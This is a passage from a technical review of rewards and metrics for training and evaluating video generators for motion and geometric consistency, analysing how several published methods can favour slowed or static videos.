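DynSC-Eval and CHScore use tracks to check whether something stays the same or stays visible. TRAJAN instead checks whether things move as they do in real footage. Allen and colleagues trained it on tracks of 4,096 points from each of 15 million real clips. One part of the model compresses a set of tracks into 8,192 numbers. The other part takes those numbers and the position of a new point in one frame, and predicts where that point is in all the other frames. The prediction can be accurate only if the point moves in a way that fits its surroundings.

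The score counts how many of the reconstructed positions are close enough to the tracker's positions, using five distances from 1 to 16 pixels. For each distance, it is

correct / (correct + false positives + false negatives)

and the final score is the average of the five results. If 80 of 100 visible positions are close enough, each of the other 20 counts as both a false positive and a false negative, so the result is 80/120, or 0.67.

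To test the score, Allen and colleagues collected their own human ratings. They first asked raters whether anything moved in the video, and showed the questions about consistency only if the answer was yes. Otherwise, a rater might give a still video full marks for consistency. On 1,144 generated videos from EvalCrafter, an older benchmark, the correlation with ratings of motion consistency was about the same for TRAJAN (0.29) as for warping error based on optical flow (0.28). On the videos with at least medium camera speed, it was 0.44 for TRAJAN and 0.21 for warping error.

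EvalCrafter's original ratings show more clearly how stillness can make a consistency score look accurate. The amount of optical flow alone had a correlation of −0.58 with rated temporal consistency, meaning people generally gave faster videos lower ratings. Warping error seemed to predict the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.61. But when Allen and colleagues compared only videos with similar amounts of motion, within the faster half of the set, warping error's correlation fell to 0.08, because it had mostly been measuring how little the videos moved. TRAJAN's correlation also fell, from 0.52 to 0.33, but it remained useful.

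TRAJAN has no built-in penalty for static videos. A point that never moves should be the easiest to reconstruct, so a frozen video probably scores well. A video can also score well when it shows an event that makes no sense. In one clip, a beer glass disappears by collapsing into the table. Raters rated the clip poorly for both consistency and realism, but all the automatic scores, including TRAJAN's, were high because the motion is smooth and easy to track.

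### DynSC-Eval as a reward

Zhang, Zhu and Chen used driving videos to test DynSC-Eval as a tracking reward, since these contain many vehicles in constant motion. They first trained the generators Wan-2.1-1.3B and SANA-2B on about 100 hours of real driving footage. The resulting models were the base models for the next stage, in which they optimized the reward with DiffusionNFT for 75 steps on 300 prompts. They also lowered the threshold for a mutation from 0.35 to 0.16. The reward is

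R = −(0.30 × spike + 0.30 × adjacent + 0.30 × worst + 0.10 × reference)

where the four terms are rescaled versions of spike rate, mean adjacent drift, worst-frame drift and mean reference drift.

A generator could avoid all of these deductions by leaving out the vehicles, so a video without any usable tracks gets a reward of −10. This teaches the generator to avoid empty roads, but it also makes differences among the other videos count for less, because training standardizes the rewards within each group of eight. Suppose seven videos have rewards of around −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the eighth is empty. The penalty raises the group's standard deviation to about 3.1, so the differences in consistency among the other seven count about 30 times less than usual.

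The penalty also doesn't apply to a road with a single parked car. The reward reduces this problem by smoothing the spike rate, which makes a result based on few tracks less extreme. If the smoothing added one imaginary track with an event and one without, a video with one clean track would have a spike rate of 1/3, and a video with ten clean tracks would have 1/12. The exact numbers depend on settings the paper doesn't give. It also doesn't report the number of vehicles per video before and after training, which would show whether the roads became emptier.

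On 100 test videos, the six measures fell by an average of 13.82% for Wan and 5.66% for SANA. Wan's dynamic degree stayed at 92%, and SANA's fell from 91% to 89%, a difference of two videos. The method also worked on longer Wan videos, reducing the measures by an average of about 11% at ten seconds and 7% at 30 seconds. Dynamic degree was 98% before and after training at both lengths.

### The reward that slowed the traffic

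Zhang, Zhu and Chen also trained Wan with only the local terms of the reward (spike rate and adjacent drift) and with only the global terms:

| Reward | Spike rate | Event rate | Adjacent drift | Endpoint drift | Mean reference drift | Worst-frame drift | Smoothness | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.6% | 9.18 | 0.106 | 0.384 | 0.239 | 0.443 | 98.35% | 92% |
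| Local only | 24.4% | 7.55 | 0.087 | 0.343 | 0.211 | 0.393 | 98.61% | 85% |
| Global only | 26.9% | 9.16 | 0.097 | 0.358 | 0.226 | 0.421 | 98.23% | 91% |
| Combined | 22.2% | 7.14 | 0.088 | 0.345 | 0.213 | 0.400 | 98.49% | 92% |

The local-only reward gave the best result on four of the six consistency measures, including all three global ones. It also lowered dynamic degree by seven points and slightly lowered the scores for aesthetics and image quality. Zhang, Zhu and Chen conclude that this training tends towards a trivial solution in which the motion slows down.

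The fall in dynamic degree, seven videos out of 100, is weak evidence by itself. If the two sets of videos were independent samples, a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in eight. The other columns make the explanation more convincing. The local-only reward reduced endpoint drift by 10.5% even though it has no global term, compared with 6.6% for the reward made of global terms. Slower traffic would explain this, since a car that turns less changes less in appearance between the first and last frames. Slower motion also raises smoothness, and the local-only model has the highest smoothness of the four.

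Training can also use tracks to reward motion. *SHIFT* (2026) computes rewards from optical flow and point tracks to counter a drop in dynamic degree in image-to-video generators.

### Does a dynamic degree of 92% rule out a slowdown?

Training with the combined reward left dynamic degree unchanged and gave the lowest spike rate and event rate. But all four of the reward's terms are lowest when nothing moves, so it still favors slower motion. Dynamic degree would not reveal a mild slowdown if the videos stayed above its threshold.

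Adjacent drift fell by 16.6% under the combined reward, and a small slowdown in the videos could account for all of it. If drift is proportional to speed, traffic moving 17% more slowly would produce the whole reduction, even if no errors were corrected. If instead the angle between neighboring embeddings is proportional to speed, drift grows roughly with the square of speed, and a 9% slowdown would be enough. In a video whose fastest parts move 40 pixels per frame, these slowdowns would reduce that speed to between 33 and 37 pixels, still well above the threshold of about 11 that WorldArena's rule gives for a picture 480 pixels high.

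Dynamic degree is also less informative for driving videos, because the camera's movement along the road is usually enough to pass the test. The other cars could turn and overtake less often, which would make their crops steadier, without changing the dynamic degree.

The event measures also depend on speed. Before training, the average adjacent drift was 0.106, not far below the 0.16 threshold for a mutation. Some events may therefore come from cars that turned quickly but correctly, and slower turns would produce fewer such events.

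The paper argues that the gains don't come from suppressed motion, citing a nearly unchanged motion score and dynamic degree. The motion score is apparently VBench's smoothness, which a slower video would raise. The score rose slightly, from 98.35% to 98.49%, about half as much as with the local-only reward. The regularization that keeps the trained model close to its base model doesn't settle the question, because dynamic degree was 91% without it.

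Still, a slowdown probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The combined reward led to fewer events than the local-only reward, although the local-only model shows clearer signs of slowing down. The global-only reward reduced all three global measures by 5% to 7% while smoothness fell slightly, so the generator can apparently reduce drift without slowing the motion. The combined reward most likely corrected some real errors, perhaps with some loss of speed. The tracks already contain each car's position in every frame, so comparing the cars' average speeds before and after training would measure any slowdown much better than dynamic degree does.

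### A learned judge that sees the tracks

The six DynSC-Eval measures follow fixed formulas. In *MotionInsight*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead trained a vision-language model to judge the tracks. SAM 3 outlines an object, CoTracker3 follows points on it, and a third program estimates the camera's movement. The vision-language model receives this information along with sampled frames and rates the object from 1 to 5 on consistency, continuity of motion and physical plausibility.

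The model learned from human ratings of about 5,500 videos. On 1,386 other videos, its rank correlations with human ratings were 0.76 for consistency, 0.63 for continuity and 0.73 for plausibility. A single volunteer who had not taken part in the ratings reached 0.73, 0.61 and 0.77. When Zhan and colleagues shuffled the order of the motion data, the model's correlations fell to between 0.11 and 0.16, so its scores depend on how the object moves over time.

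They then used the ratings to train Wan-2.1-1.3B with preference pairs. To compute a video's reward, they divided every rating by 5, multiplied each object's three results, and took the lowest product. If one dog gets 4, 4 and 4, its product is 0.51. If a second dog in the same video gets 5, 5 and 2, its product is 0.40, so the video's reward is 0.40. From the eight videos for each prompt, they paired the one with the highest reward and the one with the lowest. Twenty volunteers compared the trained generator with the original, and preferred its motion 93% of the time and its overall quality 87% of the time.

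This is better evidence of improvement than a higher training score, but it doesn't show that the videos contain as much motion as before. The judge is given the name of the object but not the text prompt, and its instructions allow for a mostly static object if that suits the scene. That is reasonable for a parked car. But if the prompt is for a running dog and the video shows one standing in a field, the judge can't detect the mismatch. Zhan and colleagues raise a related concern about Goodhart's law. The judge stays the same while the generator learns, so the generator may learn to get higher scores without making objects move more realistically.

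## Training and guiding with geometric consistency

The tracking rewards described so far follow subjects such as cars, while other rewards measure the geometric consistency of the scene around them. When the camera moves past a fence, for example, the fence should keep its shape, and the frames should look like photographs of one place. Scores for this consistency mostly rely on matching points between frames, and a generator can raise its score by moving the camera less.

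### Two tests on matched points

A photographer takes a picture of a fence, steps to the right and takes another. A nail in the fence appears in both pictures. The first picture gives the nail's direction from the camera but not its distance, so the nail could be anywhere along a straight ray. In the second picture, that ray appears as a line, called the epipolar line, and the nail must lie on it. If the nail appears off the line, either it has moved or the two pictures don't show the same scene.

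The nail's positions in the two pictures are x and x′, each written as (horizontal, vertical, 1). A 3 × 3 matrix F, which depends only on the cameras, describes the lines, and a correct match satisfies x′ᵀFx = 0. The cameras of a generated video are unknown, so a program estimates F from the matches, choosing a matrix that fits as many of them as possible. The Sampson error measures how badly a match fits. It is the square of x′ᵀFx divided by a number that reflects how much x′ᵀFx changes when the two points shift slightly, and it is roughly a squared distance in pixels.

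If the camera slides exactly sideways, all the epipolar lines are horizontal, and the Sampson error is half the square of the height difference between the two points. A nail that appears 6 pixels too high has an error of 18, but one that slips 6 pixels along the fence has an error of 0 because it is still on its epipolar line. The test therefore misses some real distortions.

Reprojection error measures geometric consistency across the whole picture. A geometry model, trained to infer three-dimensional shape from ordinary images, estimates where the camera was in each frame and how far away each pixel's content is. A program turns the pixels into colored dots in space, merges the dots from all frames into one cloud, and draws the cloud from each frame's camera position. The error is the difference between the drawn frames and the originals. If a fence bends halfway through the video, its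 dots from different frames land in different places, and the drawn frames show a smeared or doubled fence.

If nothing moves, every matched point has the same height in both frames, so the matrix for a camera moving sideways fits perfectly and the Sampson error is 0. The dots from all frames also coincide, and the drawn frames match the originals. A slow camera gets part of the same benefit because it reveals little new scenery for the generator to get wrong.

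Both tests also assume that only the camera moves. If a person walks along the fence while the camera slides sideways, their shoulders mostly stay on the horizontal lines, but a head that bobs by 4 pixels adds an error of 8. In the reprojection test, the cloud contains a copy of the person at every place they passed through, and these copies appear in the drawn frames. They count as errors even if the person and the fence look perfect. If the person stands still, the extra copies disappear.

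### Epipolar-DPO

*Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models* (Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues, 2025) uses the Sampson error to train Wan 2.1 1.3B. Its method, Epipolar-DPO, uses prompts for scenes in which only the camera moves, because walking people would distort the score. The generator makes three videos per prompt. For each video, a program matches points with SIFT, a hand-designed method from 1999, and averages the Sampson error over pairs of frames. In each preference pair, the preferred video is the one with the lower error. Kupyn and colleagues discard near-static videos and pairs of videos with similar errors.

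A slow video can still win a pair without being static. To counter this, they subtract a term from the loss, λ times the variance over time of the network's estimate of the finished video. The loss is then lower when the frames differ more from one another. They tested several values of λ:

| Model | Dynamic degree | Sampson error | Motion quality win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.751 | 0.190 | 50.0% |
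| λ = 0 | 0.627 | 0.127 | 71.5% |
| λ = 0.00001 | 0.629 | 0.130 | 70.0% |
| λ = 0.001 | 0.710 | 0.131 | 69.5% |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.860 | 0.192 | 23.5% |

The win rate is how often VideoReward, a model trained on human preferences, scored the trained generator's motion above the base model's. Without the variance term, dynamic degree fell by 0.124. With λ = 0.001, the value Kupyn and colleagues chose, it fell by 0.041, and the generator kept 94% of the improvement in Sampson error. The largest λ produced more movement than the base model had, but it eliminated the improvement in geometry and made the motion look much worse. Any change between frames raises the variance, including flicker and aimless camera swings.

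Human annotators judged 71.8% of the trained model's videos geometrically consistent, compared with 54.1% of the base model's. They preferred the trained model's motion in 53.2% of comparisons and the base model's in 18.5%, though they focused mainly on jitter and artifacts. After training, later frames were slightly less similar to the first frame (0.223 against 0.233), so the view still changed about as much over a video. The image-to-video version improved less. Its Sampson error fell from 0.215 to 0.197, and its dynamic degree fell from 0.378 to 0.343.

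Training only on static scenes could cause the generator to make everything static. Kupyn and colleagues limit this risk by training a small add-on to the network and by keeping the trained model close to the base model. They also give less weight to the early denoising steps, which largely determine the motion. This measure is mild, because in their formula as printed, the weight at the very start is still 61% of its maximum. On three sets of prompts that go beyond static scenes, VideoReward rated the trained model higher overall in about 58% of comparisons.

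The program that matches the points can also skew the training. When Kupyn and colleagues replaced SIFT with SEA-RAFT, an optical-flow model, the training favored oversaturated scenes. LightGlue, a learned matcher, found matches in the clean parts of the picture, so videos with obvious artifacts elsewhere got a low error. In another test, they trained with DRO, an alternative to DPO that doesn't tie the generator to its base model. The resulting videos had the lowest Sampson error in the comparison, 0.068, but they also had strong artifacts. VideoReward still scored them higher than the base model's videos in 64.5% of comparisons.

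### VideoGPA

In *VideoGPA*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead built preference pairs from reprojection error. They argue that a test of matched points can pass a video with frozen or collapsed regions, whereas low reprojection error requires all frames to agree on a single three-dimensional scene. This helps with partly broken videos, but a completely frozen video passes both tests.

For each prompt, the generator CogVideoX-5B made three videos, and the geometry model VGGT reconstructed the scene from ten frames of each. The image-to-video prompts described a static scene with only the camera moving, for example orbiting and then tilting upward. About 2,500 pairs were enough for training.

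Du and colleagues evaluated the results with a different geometry model, so that the generator couldn't score well just by exploiting VGGT's mistakes. In image-to-video generation, reprojection error barely changed, from 0.485 to 0.483, while epipolar error fell from 0.585 to 0.539. In text-to-video generation, reprojection error fell from 0.445 to 0.422 and epipolar error from 0.584 to 0.548. When 25 people picked the best of four image-to-video results, VideoGPA received 53.5% of the votes and Epipolar-DPO 22.4%.

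VideoGPA has a filter meant to remove videos with too little camera movement before training, but as printed it would discard almost nothing. The filter divides each camera step by the average step in the same video, averages the results, adds a small term for rotation, and discards the video if the total is below 0.001. Steps divided by their own average always average 1, however small they are. For example, steps of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and so do steps of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The actual code may differ from the printed formula.

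Even so, the average optical flow rose from 10.25 to 11.17 pixels in image-to-video generation and from 11.46 to 11.55 in text-to-video. Average flow is better evidence than dynamic degree because a general slowdown would lower it. However, Du and colleagues also removed static videos from their evaluation. If they did so before measuring flow, the averages wouldn't show whether training had made static videos more common.

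They later applied the method to Wan 2.2 5B but did not report a measure of motion for that model. On prompts that describe camera movements, the epipolar error fell from 0.594 to 0.499, but the trained model got the higher VideoReward score for following the prompt in only 35% of comparisons. One possible reason is that the camera moved less than the prompts described.

### A comparison on scenes with moving subjects

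In *WorldAlign* (October 2026), He, Ding and colleagues retrained several of these methods on scenes that contain a person, animal or vehicle. They compared Epipolar-DPO and VideoGPA with World-R1, the *GeoFlow* method (Ackermann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) and their own method, also called WorldAlign. World-R1 combines a reward for three-dimensional consistency with one for general visual quality, and periodically switches off the consistency reward so that it can also train on moving scenes. He, Ding and colleagues reproduced World-R1 without its camera-path components.

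In the table, epipolar error covers only the background. "Subject moves" is the share of videos in which a vision-language model judged that the subject moved as intended.

| Method | Epipolar error (5B) | Subject moves (5B) | Dynamic degree (5B) | Epipolar error (14B) | Subject moves (14B) | Dynamic degree (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.463 | 63% | 0.63 | 0.469 | 81% | 0.62 |
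| Epipolar-DPO | 0.268 | 43% | 0.31 | 0.215 | 53% | 0.33 |
| VideoGPA | 0.308 | 56% | 0.54 | 0.243 | 61% | 0.42 |
| World-R1 | 0.432 | 61% | 0.56 | 0.428 | 72% | 0.53 |
| GeoFlow | 0.367 | 74% | 0.67 | 0.336 | 83% | 0.65 |
| WorldAlign | 0.321 | 85% | 0.72 | 0.264 | 92% | 0.74 |

The base models are Wan 2.2 5B and Wan 2.1 14B. On both, Epipolar-DPO has the lowest error and about half the base model's dynamic degree. VideoGPA's loss of motion on the 5B model, nine videos out of 100, could be chance. Its loss of 20 on the 14B model is harder to explain by chance.

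He, Ding and colleagues compared rival methods with their own, and they trained each method only once per base model. The training data also suited the rival methods badly. Kupyn and colleagues had deliberately avoided moving subjects, as had Du and colleagues, but every picture in this data has a subject that covers 15% to 40% of the frame. The results therefore show what happens when a score that assumes a static scene is applied to a moving subject, but they don't show that the original recipes do the same damage.

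The paper also says that Epipolar-DPO has no mechanism against insufficient camera motion. Kupyn and colleagues describe two, the filter for near-static videos and the variance term, so the re-run may have left them out. That alone probably doesn't explain why the re-run lost 51% of its dynamic degree, because the original method lost only 17% without the variance term.

He, Ding and colleagues attribute VideoGPA's smaller loss to its motion filter. That explanation can be right only if the filter works differently from the printed formula.

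Human raters preferred WorldAlign to Epipolar-DPO, even though Epipolar-DPO had lower epipolar and reprojection errors. For 20 of the test prompts, three people compared videos from WorldAlign's 14B model with those from each of the other methods, judging only whether the static surroundings stayed coherent. In the comparison with Epipolar-DPO, they chose WorldAlign in 73% of judgments and Epipolar-DPO in 8%, and the rest were ties. The subject's motion may have influenced their choices.

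### WorldAlign's reward

WorldAlign scores the background and the subject separately. SAM 3 tracks the subject through the video, starting from its outline in the input image. WorldAlign leaves the subject's points out of the point cloud that VGGT reconstructs, and ignores the subject's pixels when it compares the rendered frames with the originals. A walking bear therefore doesn't appear as a row of copies in the reconstruction, and the generator can't increase this part of the reward by making the bear stand still.

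Masking does not stop the generator from slowing the camera, so WorldAlign adds a second reward:

camera reward = −max(0, 0.01 − m)

where m is the camera's average shift plus its average rotation between sampled frames. A video with m = 0.004 gets −0.006, while videos with m = 0.02 and m = 0.05 both get 0. The reward therefore sets a floor and doesn't pay for extra movement. If the angles are in radians, a camera that only turns has to turn by about 14 degrees over the clip to reach the floor.

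The third reward comes from a checklist. Before training, a vision-language model writes yes-or-no questions for each prompt about whether the subject moves as intended, whether the motion is physically plausible, and whether the shape and texture stay the same. For a bear walking down a path, one question is whether the bear visibly moves its body or limbs, not counting apparent motion from the camera. During training, another vision-language model answers the questions about each generated video, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. With four questions, a frozen bear could still get 0.5 or 0.75, so the checklist discourages freezing but doesn't rule it out.

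The program standardizes the three rewards separately within each group of eight videos, then adds them with equal weight. Standardizing magnifies small gaps, so if only one video in a group falls below the camera floor, even slightly, its camera advantage is about −2.65. If all eight are above the floor, the camera reward has no effect. The floor suits WorldAlign's training prompts, which all describe a camera movement, but it would penalize a correct video for a prompt that asks for a fixed camera.

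### Which parts preserved the motion

He, Ding and colleagues also trained Wan 2.2 5B with different parts of the reward:

| Reward | Epipolar error | Subject moves | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.463 | 63% | 0.63 |
| Direct reprojection | 0.298 | 18% | 0.24 |
| Direct + camera | 0.324 | 22% | 0.64 |
| Direct + camera + checklist | 0.338 | 55% | 0.69 |
| Masked reprojection | 0.289 | 55% | 0.42 |
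| Masked + camera | 0.317 | 64% | 0.70 |
| Masked + camera + checklist | 0.321 | 85% | 0.72 |

Direct reprojection, without masks, stopped both the camera and the subject in most videos. Adding the camera reward brought dynamic degree back to 0.64, slightly above the base model, but the camera was moving past a nearly frozen subject, which moved as intended in only 22% of videos. Someone who checked only dynamic degree would have concluded that the problem was solved. A score based on the subject's appearance would have been just as misleading, because the subject's similarity between neighboring frames was 0.963, compared with 0.922 for the base model.

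With masked reprojection, the subject still moved in 55% of videos, and most of the lost motion was camera motion. Adding the camera reward raised dynamic degree from 0.42 to 0.70 and kept 84% of the improvement in epipolar error and 74% of that in reprojection error. So the geometry apparently improved, and part of the original gain came from stopping the camera. How much came from each is uncertain, because a minimum on camera motion still allows the camera to move more slowly than it did before training.

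The checklist accounts for most of the remaining gain in subject motion, from 64% to 85%. That figure somewhat overstates WorldAlign's performance, since training directly rewarded "yes" answers to the same kind of question. The comparison between direct and masked reprojection doesn't have this problem, because neither reward used the checklist.

The masks cover only the chosen subject. Anything else that moves, such as water, leaves or people in the background, remains in the reconstruction, so the reward is still higher when those things don't move.

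### GeoFlow and the argument about wobble

GeoFlow, from May 2026, is meant for moving scenes but doesn't outline the subject. It first calculates how each pixel should move if only the camera moves, then compares this expected flow with the observed optical flow:

error = |observed − expected| / (|observed| + |expected| + 1.5)

A fence pixel that should move 10 pixels but moves 12 gets an error of 0.085. If the camera moves at half the speed, so that the pixel should move 5 pixels but moves 6, the error is 0.080, so slowing the camera barely reduces the error. For a person who walks 8 pixels per frame in front of a fixed camera, the expected flow is 0 and the error is 0.84. Walking at half the speed would lower the error to 0.73, and standing still would lower it to 0. The geometric part of the reward multiplies the score based on this error by a similar score for depth.

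The second part of the reward covers appearance. It shifts one frame along the observed flow and compares DINO embeddings of small patches with those of the next frame. This is meant to allow motion, such as a dog running, as long as the dog still looks like the same dog. The final reward gives the two parts equal weight.

Ackermann and colleagues used it to train Wan 2.1 1.3B with a version of Flow-GRPO, the online method described earlier. They also tested each part separately:

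| Reward | Sampson error | Mean flow in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.45 | 6.9 |
| Geometric part only | 3.83 | 5.8 |
| Appearance part only | 2.35 | 1.9 |
| Both parts | 2.71 | 2.6 |

With the full reward, mean flow fell by 63%. The main results don't show this drop because the four VBench scores they include are background consistency, flickering, smoothness and aesthetic quality. Slower videos tend to score better on the first three.

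Ackermann and colleagues argue that the fall in flow is misleading. They say that much of the base model's flow came from wobbling backgrounds, drifting textures and deforming objects, and that flow estimators make additional errors on such inconsistent frames. A good reward should remove this false motion. The argument is sound in principle, but false motion would have to account for most of a very large drop.

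The separate tests suggest that wobble explains only part of the lost flow. Alone, the geometric part of the reward achieved 59% of the full reward's improvement in Sampson error but caused only about a quarter of its loss of flow. (One of the paper's tables gives the base model's flow as 6.493 pixels instead of 6.943, which would make that share even smaller.) If wobble explained nearly all the lost flow, more than half of the geometric improvement should probably have reduced flow by more than that. Most of the loss came with the appearance part, which compares embeddings of neighboring frames, as the older consistency scores do.

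In another test, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the depth model with Pi3X. Sampson error fell further, to 1.61, but flow also fell, to 1.8 pixels. They acknowledge that at such extreme consistency, making the video more rigid begins to directly reduce natural motion. They also say the reward may remove acceptable movement from things that are neither clearly rigid nor clearly separate objects, such as a waving tent.

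To separate real motion from artifacts, they had Gemini 3.0 Flash rate the motion in each video from 0 to 10:

| Prompts | Base model | GeoFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Static scene, short prompt | 6.32 | 6.50 |
| Static scene, long prompt | 5.60 | 5.80 |
| Moving scene, short prompt | 6.01 | 6.55 |
| Moving scene, long prompt | 6.13 | 6.45 |

The ratings improved in all four groups, but they combine the amount of motion with its quality. Gemini's instructions were to rate a clean static video about 5, a moving video with artifacts below 5, and a clean moving video above 5. If the base model shows a dog sprinting with warped legs and the trained model shows it walking normally, the rating can rise from 4 to 7 even though the dog has slowed down. The ratings therefore support the claim that the motion became cleaner, but they can't show that the amount of motion stayed the same.

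The re-run by He, Ding and colleagues supports the same conclusion. GeoFlow slightly raised dynamic degree on both generators, and the subject moved as intended in 74% of the 5B videos, up from 63%. This is good evidence that GeoFlow doesn't freeze subjects, and the group had no reason to favor it. But dynamic degree doesn't detect a slowdown if the motion stays above its threshold, and the re-run used larger generators that start from a picture. GeoFlow's videos most likely still move, but more slowly and with less wobble.

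He, Ding and colleagues raise a different objection. GeoFlow identifies moving objects by flow that camera motion doesn't account for, but a bending wall produces such flow too. They show examples in which this kind of cue marks both a bear and the distorted background behind it as moving. A method that gives less weight to these areas partly ignores the errors it should correct. An outline of the bear avoids this problem because it depends on what the object is, not how it moves.

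The objection applies more directly to *VGGRPO* (An, Kupyn and colleagues, 2026), which filters out moving regions completely, according to He, Ding and colleagues. VGGRPO's main innovation is to save time by connecting the generator's latents directly to a geometry model, which removes the need to decode every video into pixels before calculating the reward. The method can also be used on moving scenes if the geometry model handles them.

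VGGRPO also rewards smooth camera movement. It computes an error by dividing the change in the camera's velocity by the sum of the speeds before and after the change. A steady camera has an error of 0, and one that suddenly reverses at the same speed has an error of 1. Halving every speed leaves the error unchanged, so this part of the reward doesn't favor a slower camera, although the reprojection part still can. He, Ding and colleagues left VGGRPO out of their comparison because its code was not public.

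### Guidance with GeCo

*GeCo* (Gu, Hur and colleagues, 2025) introduces a differentiable measure of geometric consistency for static scenes, which can rate finished videos and guide a generator. It combines two errors for each pixel. One is the difference between the observed flow and the flow expected from the camera's motion, divided by the focal length. The other is the relative error in depth after projecting one frame into another. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, a flow error of 5 pixels at a focal length of 500 pixels and a depth error of 3 centimeters at 3 meters are each 0.01, so the combined error is about 0.014.

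The flow and depth errors detect different faults. When a new object appeared in a spot that something had briefly hidden, the flow error detected almost nothing because there was no earlier point to match. The depth error located the new objects fairly well, and combining the two errors worked better still. The flow error was more sensitive than the depth error to subtle bending of surfaces.

Gu and colleagues used GeCo to compare eight generators on 80 prompts for static scenes filmed by a moving camera. They also measured total motion, the average flow summed over the whole video as a percentage of the picture's diagonal. The results for indoor scenes were:

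| Generator | GeCo error | Total motion |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX1.5 | 0.116 | 14% |
| LTX-Video | 0.038 | 21% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.115 | 47% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.153 | 57% |
| Sora 2 | 0.226 | 71% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.244 | 107% |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.143 | 122% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.196 | 136% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that LTX-Video and CogVideoX1.5 are consistent partly because their videos contain so little motion. The rank correlation between motion and error in the table is 0.67, which is fairly strong for eight models, but there are exceptions. HunyuanVideo has almost nine times as much motion as CogVideoX1.5 and only a slightly higher error. A slow camera also doesn't guarantee good geometry. On scenes with reflections and fine patterns, CogVideoX1.5 had the least motion and the highest error, 0.528.

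Gu and colleagues used GeCo to guide CogVideoX-5B. They calculated the error on a few decoded frames and used its gradient to correct the latents. The first three of the 50 denoising steps get no correction, so that the overall layout can form. The remaining steps get two or three corrections each, 111 in total.

On 45 prompts, guidance lowered the GeCo error by 8%, from 0.147 to 0.135. MEt3R, a consistency measure not used in the guidance, improved only from 0.100 to 0.098. Gu and colleagues think MEt3R is insensitive to the improvement, and their tests with artificially warped frames support this. Part of the gain could also be specific to GeCo.

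GeCo guidance also reduced unwanted object motion. Generators tend to make a globe spin even when the prompt describes a static one, and they have similar trouble keeping a dog still while the camera circles it. With guidance, the globe and the dog both stayed still, as the prompts specified, while the camera kept moving around the dog. But GeCo treats all motion that isn't due to the camera as an error, so the same guidance would presumably also slow a dog that the prompt describes as running.

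Kupyn and colleagues found guidance with a depth-based reprojection error less effective than training. Guidance reached a Sampson error of 0.168, compared with 0.190 for the base model and 0.131 for Epipolar-DPO, and took 20% longer than Epipolar-DPO to generate a video. Neither study reports how much motion the guided videos contained, so a slower camera could account for some of the improvement in both.

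## Motion terms in the reward and checks on the trained generator

Most of the rewards described so far are highest for a video in which nothing moves. To counter this, researchers add a motion term, a part of the reward that a still video can't satisfy. Let m be the amount of motion in a video, for example the average optical flow in pixels per frame. Motion terms take four main forms:

| Form | Formula | Behavior it invites |
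|---|---|---|
| Growing bonus | k × m | Shaking, flicker, exaggerated movement |
| Floor | min(m/τ, 1) | Moving just fast enough to reach τ |
| Window | exp(−(m − m₀)²/2σ²) | The same moderate speed for every prompt |
| Required path | Share of the path completed | Changing the scene to make the path easier |

A bonus proportional to optical flow has no upper limit, so a video of a dog moving 40 pixels per frame gets four times the bonus of one in which the dog moves 10. Flicker and camera shake also produce optical flow, and both are easier to generate than a convincing run.

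A floor, such as WorldAlign's camera reward, removes the incentive to exaggerate motion because movement beyond the threshold τ earns no extra reward. But if the other reward terms favor slow movement, the generator can drift down to τ. A window also penalizes too much movement, but its formula sets the same ideal speed for a sprint and a stroll.

### The dynamic-tracking reward

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, trained Wan 2.1 1.3B with a mixture of rewards. Most of the mixture came from learned models of human preference, which on their own almost stopped the videos from moving. Choi and colleagues therefore added a dynamic-tracking reward, which, despite its name, doesn't follow objects or points. RAFT measures the flow in eight pairs of neighboring frames, spread over a video of 53 frames. For each pair k,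 the program averages the fastest 5% of movements, as dynamic degree does, to get mₖ. The reward is

average over the eight pairs of min(mₖ/τ, 1)

The threshold τ is 11.25 pixels for a video 480 pixels high, the same as WorldArena's. If a dog moves 6 pixels per frame in four of the pairs and 20 in the other four, the reward is 0.77.

| Reward | Dynamic degree | VBench overall score |
|---|---|---|
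| Base model | 54.17% | 76.02 |
| First preference mixture | 2.78% | 71.04 |
| Second preference mixture | 5.56% | 80.39 |
| Second mixture with dynamic tracking | 75.00% | 84.13 |

The second preference mixture raised the overall score by more than four points but reduced the number of moving videos by nine-tenths. Adding the motion term restored the movement and raised the overall score further. Subject consistency also rose, from 91.78% for the base model to 98.31%, so there was no trade-off between motion and consistency on VBench.

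The dynamic degree of 75% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward is nearly the same calculation and the generator was in effect trained on the test. A video of a dog swaying back and forth by 12 pixels per frame earns the full reward even though the dog stays in place, and so does a video in which the camera pans past a motionless dog. None of the published scores measures speed, so they can't show whether the videos now move just fast enough to count as dynamic.

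One side effect is that VBench's flickering score fell from 98.95% to 97.25%, which means the average change in a pixel between frames rose from 2.7 to 7.0 brightness levels. VBench uses prompts for static scenes for this score, so either those scenes shimmer more or some of them now move. Sharper pictures with more contrast could also account for part of the change.

### Why the second version has an upper limit

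For SkyReels, a generator that starts from a picture, Choi and colleagues changed the reward to a bounded window. They first subtract the median flow of all pixels from mₖ, which cancels most of an even camera pan. If m is the average result over the eight pairs, the reward is

clip((m − 3)/2) × clip((8 − m)/3)

where clip limits each factor to between 0 and 1. The reward is 0 up to 3 pixels per frame, rises to 1 at 5 pixels and returns to 0 at 8.

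Choi and colleagues say they wanted to stop the reward from increasing continually with flow. The cap in the first version already did that, but the window also penalizes excessive flow. If the fastest parts of a small subject jerk by 9 pixels per frame in front of a fixed camera, the new reward is 0, whereas the first version would give 0.96 at this resolution.

Subtracting the median prevents a panning camera from earning the reward, but only if everything in view is about equally far away. If the camera slides sideways past a frozen dog, the dog might shift by 15 pixels per frame because it is close, while the distant background shifts by 10. The difference of 5 pixels earns the full reward. Conversely, if a running dog fills more than half of the picture, the median comes from the dog's own movement, and subtracting it cancels most of that movement.

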